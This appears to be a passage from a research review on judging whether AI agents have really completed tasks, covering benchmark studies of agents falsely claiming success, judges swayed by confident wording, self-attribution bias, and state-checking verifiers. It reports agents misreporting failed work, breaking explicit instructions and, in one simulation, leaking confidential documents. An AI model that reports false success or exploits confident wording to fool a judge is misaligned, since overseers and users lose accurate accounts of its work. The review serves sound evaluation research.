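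In 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,600, the agent misreported its own work. Typically, it said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was untrue. In over a quarter of these episodes, the agent also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not sessions, and a session can contain several episodes. A false report counts only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat, so the data omit the false reports that nobody noticed, for which a judge would be most useful.

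The share of episodes with a false report rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more common in absolute terms. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either type of session, code editor or command line. Part of the rise may be due to command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months and had a higher share of episodes with false reports (27%, compared with 20% in editors).

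Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for working code and for responses that look complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Newer models still make false claims

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot, and had to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they had completed a task, such as hanging a mug on a rack. Each agent made three attempts at 25 tasks. To finish, it called a function named `done` and stated whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the result.

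| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts (of 75) | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failed, and the agent claimed success | 3 (15%) | 13 (34%) | 11 (27%) |
| Failed, and the agent admitted it | 14 (70%) | 14 (37%) | 12 (29%) |
| Failed without a claim | 3 (15%) | 11 (29%) | 18 (44%) |
| Success claims that were right | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

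In every attempt without a claim, the agent hit a limit on tool calls or time before it could make one. If we leave these attempts out, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in about half of its failures (13 of 27 and 11 of 23), compared with 3 of 17 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents reported only two of the 126 successful attempts in the table as failures.

GPT-6 Astra's claims of success were more reliable partly because it completed more tasks, which makes any such claim more likely to be right. Even if Claude Opus 5 had succeeded as often as GPT-6 Astra, with the same error rates it had in the benchmark's harness, about 89% of its success claims would have been right, still below 95%.

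These numbers are small, and judging a robot's work from images is different from reading tool outputs. Still, the results suggest that models differ widely in how honestly they report failure, and that even strong models can be unreliable.

### False success in customer service and personal apps

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026), Advani measured how often agents claim to have completed a task when the environment contradicts the claim, and whether judges notice these "false successes". For example, an airline agent might write that it has refunded $686 to the customer's card when the database contains no such refund.

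The first part uses 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The runs came from eight model families. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message:

- **False success (616 runs, 36%).** The message claims that the agent has completed an action.
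- **Honest failure (753 runs, 44%).** The agent admits that it can't do the task, transfers the customer to a person, or asks whether it should proceed.
- **Ambiguous (361 runs, 21%).** The message fits both descriptions or neither.

False successes made up 45% of the failures for the airline and 48% for the shop, but only 3% for the phone company. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. About 10% of all airline and shop runs were false successes.

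The phone company's figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can also act on the system and see whether a repair has worked. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check discourages false claims, but points out that only one domain had such a check and that it may differ from the others in other ways.

Longer reasoning didn't prevent false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, had the highest share of false claims of any model. In its false successes, its reasoning often contained an argument that the action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had.

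The second part uses AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When the agents finish, they record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had reported "success".

That percentage excludes runs that stopped without recording a status. The two agent designs in this part produced 1,042 of those, and counting them as failures too lowers the share of false successes to 49%. The agents also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

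Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls, while those that admitted failure averaged 37. The agents that claimed success seem to have concluded too quickly that a simple task was done.

### Can a judge tell false successes from true ones?

Advani then gave judges about 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each used five prompts:

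- The judge reads the whole record and decides whether the agent completed the task.
- It reads the record without the agent's closing message.
- It reads the whole record and goes through a checklist first.
- It reads only the user's requests, the tool calls and the tool outputs.
- It goes through the record turn by turn before it decides.

The judge returned "true" or "false" for completion and a confidence between 0 and 1. These combine into a score, the judge's estimate of the probability that the task is complete. "True" with a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9, and "false" with the same confidence gives 0.1.

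The study measures accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen true success higher than a randomly chosen false success, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that guesses gets 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or on where a developer sets the threshold for stopping.

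| Judge | Whole record | Without the closing message | Best of the five prompts | With the task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.573 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.554 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.528 |

The best result, 0.64, is poor. If a judge always states the same confidence, AUROC depends only on its yes-or-no verdicts:

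AUROC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2.

A score of 0.64 then means the two rates differ by only 28 percentage points. For example, the judge might accept 90% of true successes and 62% of false ones.

The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against these judges. In that test, three of them also received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the actions the agent was supposed to take. Comparing those actions with the tool calls in the record should settle many cases, but none of the three judges did better than it had with its best ordinary prompt.

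The differences between the prompts may be due to chance, because an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 with about 100 cases of each kind.

### Do judges follow confident wording?

According to Advani, judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. A false success contains such a message, so the judge may accept it without looking for a successful tool call.

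In pairs of one false success and one honest failure, the judges gave the false success the higher "complete" score 70% to 82% of the time. On average, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B differed by 0.27 to 0.36 between runs with confident wording and runs with an admission of failure.

This comparison doesn't establish much on its own. The judge should return "no" for both runs, but an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed, so even a reliable judge would be more certain about the honest run. However, the gap also appeared when the prompt excluded everything the agent had written and kept only requests, tool calls and outputs. Something in the agents' actions must therefore have made the false successes look more complete.

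A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of wording. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite each closing message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. In one case, GPT-4o replaced the agent's statement that it couldn't process a refund with a statement that the refund had been approved. Among the 45 runs in which the agent had explicitly admitted failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%).

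Only the closing message differed, so its wording must have changed the verdicts. A general tendency to accept work couldn't explain this, since a judge that accepts everything would have accepted the original version too. But about three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same, so the judges didn't rely on wording alone. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's stated reasoning can also sway a judge, even when the agent's actions are unchanged.

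### Weaknesses in the design

**Text patterns define the false-success labels.** The benchmark determines whether a tau2-bench run failed. A program then classifies whether the failure counts as a false success by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and for signs of an honest failure such as "I cannot". A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

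The program doesn't check whether the agent's claim is true. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a new booking, and the agent issues the refund, reports it truthfully and forgets the booking. If its message contains one of the phrases and no sign of failure, the run counts as a false success. A judge should still return "no" because the booking is missing, but the agent made no false statement.

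The patterns also make the test harder than judging ordinary failures. The program selected every false success for wording that suggests completion, and the comparison with true successes leaves out the honest failures, which are easier to recognize. The 0.64 is therefore closer to measuring how well a judge does when the program calls it only after the agent has claimed to be done, and doesn't measure how well judges recognize failure in general.

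**The judges were older models without tools.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the five, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. None could query the database to check whether a refund existed. The results may not apply to current models or to judges with tools.

The AppWorld test contains only failures: 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. Three judges read the names of the API calls an agent had made, and two of the three prompts also included the task. The highest AUROC was 0.537, which Advani interprets as a failure by the judges.

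The agent hadn't completed the task in any of the 200 runs. A perfect completion judge would return "no" every time, and if it were equally confident each time, its AUROC would be 0.5. So a judge with an AUROC near 0.5 could be perfect or could be guessing. The false positive rate would be more informative. Here, it is the share of the 200 runs that a judge called complete.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368, and 0.289 when it also saw the task. Both scores are well below 0.5, so it usually considered the false successes more complete than the honest failures. The scores don't measure whether it accepted either kind.

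### A simple classifier did better, but only on familiar tasks

Advani also trained small classifiers that use only the frequencies of words and pairs of words. On tau2-bench tasks that weren't in its training data, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a model judge takes about four seconds.

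The false successes were selected using text patterns, so a word-based classifier might just have learned those patterns. Advani tested this by removing the 30 most important words and phrases, and AUROC fell by only 0.001. A classifier that didn't use the closing message did almost as well as one that used only that message (0.924 versus 0.934). So the signal isn't only in the phrases that defined the labels. But these high scores appear to come from splits in which the same tasks could occur in both training and test data, so the classifier may partly have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

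The classifiers' advantage over the judges nearly disappeared in a new domain. When the classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly better than the best judge. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier improved to 0.83, but a more complex one fell to 0.54. A developer would therefore need labelled runs from their own agent, and would have to check that the classifier works on that agent's runs.

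Advani also reports that when a person reviews the 10% of runs that each method rates most suspicious, the classifier's picks include 72% of the false successes and the best judge's only 13%. These percentages aren't comparable, because the precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes.

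The classifier still seems better than the judge. Half the runs it flagged were false successes, about seven times their share of its set of runs. Of the runs the judge flagged, 58% were false successes, only 1.3 times their share of the judge's set. But this comparison doesn't support the claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human work.

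For AppWorld, the gap between the classifier's 0.95 and the judges' 0.54 is even less meaningful, because the two were doing different things. The classifier had learned to distinguish false successes from honest failures, while the judges had to decide whether each task was complete, and none of the tasks were.

### Judging one's own work

In the plain agent loop, the model that did the work also decides whether it is finished. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models are too lenient in this position. They presented the same action in different places in a conversation and had the model rate it:

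- **In a new conversation.** The action appears in the user's message, and the model only rates it.
- **After a previous turn.** The action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **In the same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one experiment, models wrote code to fix reported software bugs and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. Tests showed which fixes worked. When the models rated the fixes in a new conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the fix was in a previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Compared with the new conversation, ratings rose mostly for broken code, so the bias was strongest where it could cause a false claim of completion.

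In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. In some cases, it rated the leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the question followed its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was much weaker, or absent, when another model or a person had produced the action. An agent's self-checks may therefore look reliable when developers test them on a fixed set of examples from other sources, and then fail on the agent's own work.

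These findings support Anthropic's argument for giving a grader its own context. OpenHands' separate judge resembles the new conversation in this study, while Codex, where the working model judges whether it has met its own goal, is closer to the other two conditions. The judge may not need to be a different model, since the 0.99 came from models that rated their own code in a new conversation. But the study used models from 2025 and earlier and tested mostly individual actions, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for a judge that reads a long run.

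Many earlier studies reported *self-preference*, a related problem in which a judge rates its own output above that of other models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that much of this can be measurement error. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Because every selection drew on the same prewritten sentences, a judge couldn't recognize its own writing style.

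Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. But some models made better selections, which other judges also rated highly, and some judges were more generous than others. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both differences and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on average when the prompt labeled it as their own than when the prompt labeled it as another model's. This was true whether or not the label was correct, and all ten judges showed the effect.

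This differs from the result of Khullar and colleagues, who found that just telling a model it had written something had little effect. The tasks may explain the difference. A story selection has no right answer, so a judge has little besides authorship to rely on, whereas code either works or doesn't. Completion judging involves both kinds of task, such as deciding whether a test suite passes or whether a travel plan is "good enough". Leaving the author's identity out of the judge's prompt has no downside, so it seems a sensible precaution for both.

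## What evidence does a judge need to see?

A completion judge can work from four kinds of evidence. Suppose the traveller asks an agent to book flight B with one checked bag:

- **The final reply alone.** The judge reads "I've booked flight B with one checked bag" and has to take the agent's word for it.
- **The full trajectory.** The judge also reads the tool calls and outputs, such as a booking call and the response "success". Claude Code's `/goal` judge works from this kind of record.
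- **Selected evidence for each requirement.** The judge gets a few records for each thing the traveller asked for, such as one that shows the flight and another that shows the bag.
- **The environment itself.** The judge, or a program, looks up the reservation in the airline's system.

### The reply alone or every step

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge gains from reading an agent's steps. The agent handled refund requests at a simulated support desk, where it had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and then reply.

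A script did this correctly every time. Mohammadi then changed one step in a correct run and replayed it, so that the tool outputs still matched the calls. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault. Each faulty run has a *clean parent*, the correct run it came from, so nobody had to label the runs by hand.

In one of the six faults, a premature stop, the agent confirms eligibility, tells the customer "I am looking into this and will get back to you," and stops without refunding or escalating anything.

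Two judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One read only the request and the final reply, while the other read the whole run and had to check each step. Both looked for faults, so a flagged run counts as a "no" here.

| Premature stops | Reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs rejected | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Clean parents rejected | 17 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 4% |
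| True positive rate | 66% | 100% |
| Paired discrimination | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The reply-only judge rejected all 50 faulty runs, but it also rejected about a third of the clean parents, so it would have rejected some of those 50 even without the fault. *Paired discrimination* corrects for this by subtracting the share of clean parents rejected from the share of faulty runs rejected. It is 0.66 (100% − 34%) for the reply-only judge and 0.96 (96% − 0%) for the judge that checked each step. On these pairs, it equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a judge that always returns the same verdict scores zero.

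The correction matters even more for faults that leave the reply unchanged. In one such fault, the agent refunds the full price although a restocking fee applies, but the reply still gives the correct, lower amount. The reply-only judge rejected 76% of these runs, but it rejected the clean parents, for which it read exactly the same text, just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero. The judge that checked each step rejected all 50 of these runs and none of the clean ones.

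A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected nearly every run. When told to check each step, it rejected 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones, so its paired discrimination was about zero.

A judge that reads every step may still not check the reply against them. In another fault, the agent handles the refund correctly but adds a false statement to the reply, for example that it has also cancelled a subscription. The step-checking judge's paired discrimination was only 0.18 on these runs. It caught an invented voucher 8 times out of 8, but the other three invented statements only once in 42 runs. In one case, it found all six steps correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A developer may need a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool outputs.

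### Early stops by a real agent

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they read. In a later experiment, Mohammadi tested all four combinations. These are the results for premature stops:

| Paired discrimination | Asked about the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Reads every step | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The gap between the two original designs shrank from 0.30 to 0.10, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The rerun used a newer version of the software that runs the model, which changed the reply-only judge's verdict on 111 of 400 runs but the step-checking judge's verdict on only 8. Judges still needed to see the steps to catch faults that leave the reply unchanged, but the steps seem to help less with premature stops, where the reply contains a clue.

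Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker faulted 13 of the runs, all because the model stopped too early. The reply-only judge rejected 11 of those 13, and the step-checking judge rejected 6. However, the reply-only judge also rejected 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-checking judge rejected 4.

By this count, the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by about 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge, so reading the steps gave no clear advantage here. In the seven early stops that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The artificial stops all ended with the same holding message, which was much easier to recognize.

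Thirteen cases are too few to rank the judges, and the same model acted as both agent and judge. The main experiment used only one synthetic support desk, one fault per run and two small models from 2024. It shows that a judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input, but its other rates may not apply to current models or real tasks. The step-checking judge took 10.4 seconds per run, compared with 3.5 for the reply-only judge.

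### Matching evidence to each requirement

A long run can contain hundreds of screenshots, only one of which shows the bag fee. If the judge gets all of them, it may overlook that one, and if it gets only the last few, the bag fee may not be among them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge called the Universal Verifier that selects evidence separately for each requirement:

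1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, from the request alone.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It extracts evidence from the chosen screenshots.
4. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots. If the agent claimed something that the screenshots contradict, the two scores differ.
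5. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
6. It gives a process score and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

The model writes the rubric before it sees the run because a rubric written afterwards tends to fit whatever the agent did. If an agent reported only fares, the rubric might leave out the bag requirement. But early versions also included requirements the user had never stated, which led to wrong rejections. Some criteria are conditional. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, only one of the two criteria should count.

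The process score measures how well the agent worked, while the outcome verdict records whether the user got what they asked for. If a login page stops an agent from adding the right product to the cart, the agent can get full marks for process but still fail on outcome. A completion judge needs the outcome verdict to decide whether the task is done. The process score could help decide whether to retry, because failing despite a good process suggests that another attempt may hit the same obstacle.

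Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with judges from two earlier benchmarks for web agents. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole, but not the final answer. People labelled whether each run had succeeded in two sets, the first with 140 runs and the second with 106.

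| Judge and model | False positive rate, first set | True positive rate, first set | False positive rate, second set | True positive rate, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

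The three judges that used GPT-5.2 give the fairest comparison. Among them, the Universal Verifier had the lowest false positive rate on both sets, so its advantage doesn't come only from a better model. But it still rejected about three in ten successful runs, and each of those rejections would be a false continue in a live loop.

The 1% is probably too optimistic, because the team had improved the verifier over 32 experiments using the first set. The second set, labelled by outside annotators, is a better test. Its published scores imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. With so few successes, a false positive rate of 8% gives a precision of only about 62%, though the other two judges with GPT-5.2 reached about 35%.

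Matched evidence can also help human judges. After the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure.

### Reading the state of the environment

Screenshots don't always show whether a task is done. In an example from *OpenComputer*, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells, but typed both words into one. The screen looked almost right, but a program that read the file could check exactly what each cell contained.

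This helps explain why *OpenComputer*'s programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, compared with 95 for a model judge that used the action log and screenshots. However, the programs had already gone through a round of repairs. Before the repairs, they agreed with people 85.2% of the time on the same 120 tasks, against 79.2% for the model judge, a lead of about 6 percentage points rather than 15.

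To find errors in the programs, the researchers ran an agent on 450 separate practice tasks and compared each program's verdict with a model's. The use of separate tasks suggests that the 120 tasks were a fair test, but *OpenComputer* also describes making the same repairs to randomly chosen tasks from the finished benchmark. It doesn't say whether the 120 were excluded, so the 113 may partly reflect repairs made on the test tasks. The benchmark also left out tasks that code couldn't check, which favours the programs.

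A state check is especially useful when a task has many similar parts. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three AI conferences from 2013 to 2019. The agent claimed to be done when only 8 cells had a city. The check read the required cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were present. An agent without the check left many cells blank, pasted a search query into one, and ran out of steps.

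A judge that read only the last few lookups might have found nothing wrong, because each one could have been correct. But the check in this example tested whether cities were present, so a cell with the wrong city might still pass unless the check also compared it with a source.

Wu and colleagues also tested their judge on 354 finished desktop runs. Its true positive rate was 81% when it could use *probes* (checks that read files, web addresses or application data) and 67% when it had only screenshots. The published scores imply a precision of roughly 72% with probes and 73% without.

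The judge with probes had similar precision to the judge without them but a higher true positive rate, so it also accepted more failed runs. If 62% of the runs were successes, which was this agent's overall success rate with the same model, the false positive rate would be roughly 50% with probes and 40% without. The probes therefore seem to have reduced false continues but increased false stops.

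When the two versions disagreed during a run, the version with probes was right in 63 of 100 reviewed cases and the screenshot version in 31, with 6 unclear. When the probes were wrong, it was typically because they read outdated information or something only loosely related to the requirement. Wu and colleagues suggest using both kinds of evidence.

### Judges that can use tools

A judge with tools can choose what evidence to read, for example by opening a file that the agent claims to have saved, whereas someone has to decide in advance what a fixed program will read.

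Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs from 155 tasks, which involved web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the state it had left, then let the judge inspect that state. The table gives F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
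|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools raised both scores by about 13 points. The gains were largest for office documents. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on presentation tasks but by less than 2 on database tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored higher without tools than GPT-5 mini did with them. F1 doesn't show whether the tools mainly prevented false stops or false continues.

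Gathering more evidence usually helped the judges more than reasoning longer. Shi and colleagues varied the limit on rounds of tool calls for some kinds of tasks, and DeepSeek's scores on those tasks rose when the limit was higher. Higher reasoning settings didn't consistently help either model.

A judge that gathers evidence also needs a rule for what to do when it finds too little. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can return "success", "fail" or "abstain". The judge first explores the application to find where its data is stored, then writes a list of requirements and checks them using screenshots, files or databases.

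VeriCUA separates *attested* evidence, such as a file it has read, from *asserted* evidence, such as the agent's statement that it saved the file. An assertion can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that a requirement is met. This guards against confident wording by the agent. When VeriCUA can inspect the machine, it counts a requirement as met once one reading of lasting data confirms it, and as unmet only once two separate checks contradict it. If a necessary requirement stays unresolved and no other has failed, VeriCUA abstains.

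The tests covered Android apps, desktop software and scientific software. One comparison judge read the recorded run, including its screenshots. The other was a program that a model wrote separately for each task.

| | Android apps | Desktop software | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, judge using screenshots | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False positive rate, generated program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
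| False positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| True positive rate, judge using screenshots | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| True positive rate, generated program | 84.8% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| True positive rate, VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| VeriCUA's accuracy on those runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a "fail", so it can never produce a false positive. This improves VeriCUA's false positive rate but doesn't fully explain it. A judge that just rejected more runs would also miss many true completions, while VeriCUA's true positive rate was close to the screenshot judge's in two environments and much higher in the third. VeriCUA's accuracy on decided runs is harder to compare with the other judges' accuracy, because VeriCUA could skip the difficult cases.

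VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. In a live loop, the abstentions would leave 18% to 30% of runs without a verdict, and the developer would have to decide whether the agent should continue, gather more evidence or ask the user.

The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own checking programs, not from people. On Android, VeriCUA could read all the data those programs could, so it may agree with them partly because it read the same data. An agent that books flights on an airline's website would rarely have such access.

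### Reading the result back, and when to do it

The state of the environment can also change after the agent reports success. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) studied this using a real data service spread over several sites. Agents based on seven models had to copy a file to another site or delete a file from every site. The service can accept a request immediately but take many seconds to carry it out.

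A program outside the agent checked the service every three seconds until a 30-second deadline, and counted the task as complete if the required state appeared in time. The researchers then compared this result with four simpler ways to decide whether a task was complete. In the ordinary copying runs, 33 of 56 tasks were completed in time. For deletion, 40 of 56 were.

| Basis for the decision | Incomplete copies accepted (of 23) | Complete copies not accepted (of 33) | Incomplete deletions accepted (of 16) |
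|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model judge that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

For copying, relying on the agent's own report gave a false positive rate of 91%. A single check of the service lowered that to 4% and accepted every completed copy. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged from the transcript, made no false positives but rejected or failed to decide on 61% of the completed copies. It accepted none of the 56 deletions, although 40 were complete, and gave no definite verdict on 44. Its false positive rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize unfinished work.

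With only one reading, 9 of the 16 incomplete deletions were accepted as complete, possibly because the signs of a deletion, such as a missing path and erased data, can appear at different times. The program that kept checking until the deadline made no errors in this comparison, but only because its verdict defined the right answer.

Telling agents to check their own work may not solve the problem. Of the 21 false reports about copying, 20 came after the agent had read something back from the service. In six of those 20 cases, the agent found nothing at the target site and still reported success. In five, it treated the accepted transfer job as proof that the file had arrived. In four, it read the total size of a folder instead of the size of the file. The remaining five copies did arrive, but after the deadline.

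In another test, agents received the exact condition and deadline and an instruction to keep checking. These clear instructions improved the agents' work much more than their reports. Missed copies fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still reported 6 of the 8 as complete.

Orzechowski and colleagues also used the outside program to control live runs. If the condition wasn't met, the program waited, sent the agent back or eventually ended the run. It accepted 109 of 112 copying tasks and ended the other three as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109. Many of these tasks, including all those the researchers had deliberately delayed, met the condition only after the original deadline.

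### What programmatic checks cost and miss

Running a state check can take little computing power. In the data-service study, the program made about 32 readings per ordinary copying task, and checking 100 tasks at once used a third of one processor core. For the two models with recorded bills, controlling the run this way raised spending on the model by 5% to 17%.

Writing the checks takes more work. *OpenComputer* needed an average of 17.7 ways to inspect each application and 6.9 checks for each task. Models wrote this code, but faults in it caused 76 disagreements in the 450 practice runs. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of them.

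In one case, the checking program looked for tags in a database file where darktable, a photo editor, no longer stored them, so it rejected four requirements that the agent had met. A strict rule can also reject work done in a different order. Mohammadi's rule required the support agent to follow the correct script's exact sequence. It caught all 50 runs with the wrong tool call and passed every clean run, but it rejected 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the basic checker had accepted.

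A program can also be too lenient, because it checks only what its author thought to include. The copying check compared the file's size but not its contents, so a damaged file of the right size would pass. Likewise, a check that finds a reservation for flight B might miss that the agent had also bought travel insurance.

Some requirements are hard to express as code, and *OpenComputer* excluded 17 tasks for this reason. For example, a program could confirm that a diagram contained an arrow but not reliably determine whether the arrow connected the right two boxes. A model still has to look at the screen to judge requirements like this.

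## How are judges tested against human labels, and how well do they do?

When no program can check whether a task is complete, a judge's error rates have to be measured against human labels. A tester collects records of agents' runs, has people mark each one complete or incomplete, and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. Some studies report only *agreement*, the share of cases where the label and verdict match, which can be high even if the judge accepts most unfinished work.

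### How to run the test

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, give a good example. In their benchmark, agents use simulated phone apps to carry out requests that involve pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether each agent completed its task. The team tested this judge as follows:

1. They drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agent setups.
2. Three people who build tool-using agents labelled all 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts.
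3. The labellers got the same information as the judge, including its instructions, the criteria for completing each task and the changes in the apps' databases.
4. The team compared the labellers with each other. Any two of them agreed on 89% of runs, on average.
5. The team took the majority label for each run and counted both kinds of error.

The judge accepted 32 of the 44 complete runs (a true positive rate of 73%) and 2 of the 56 incomplete ones (a false positive rate of 4%).

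The test sample should resemble the records the judge will score in use. Ma and colleagues sampled finished runs, which suits a judge that scores finished runs. If a program calls the judge after every tool output, the tester also needs records from the middle of runs, such as the flight search that has three fares but no bag fees. Records from one run share most of their text, so 50 records from 5 runs contain much less information than 50 records from 50 runs.

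Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they label, because it can influence them. Some outside annotators changed their minds after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. Many of those changes may have been corrections, but they would raise the measured agreement even if the verifier was wrong.

The test measures different things depending on what the labellers can see. If a booking service wrongly reports "success", a labeller who reads only the transcript will probably mark the run complete, and so will the judge. The test counts this as agreement, even though no seat was booked. Giving the labeller and the judge the same information is a fair way to test how well the judge reads its evidence. Testing whether its verdicts are true requires labellers who have more information than the judge, such as access to the reservation system.

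Both error rates also need confidence intervals. With 2 errors in 56 cases, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1% to 12%. If a judge makes five independent checks of incomplete work, a 1% rate produces a false stop in 5% of runs, and a 12% rate produces one in 47%.

The tester should fix the judge's prompt and threshold before labelling the test cases. Luo's stopping judge, for example, was much less precise on new questions than on those used to set its threshold.

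### Agreement that comes from guessing

Suppose 90 of 100 runs are complete. A judge that returns yes every time agrees with people on 90% of them, without reading anything.

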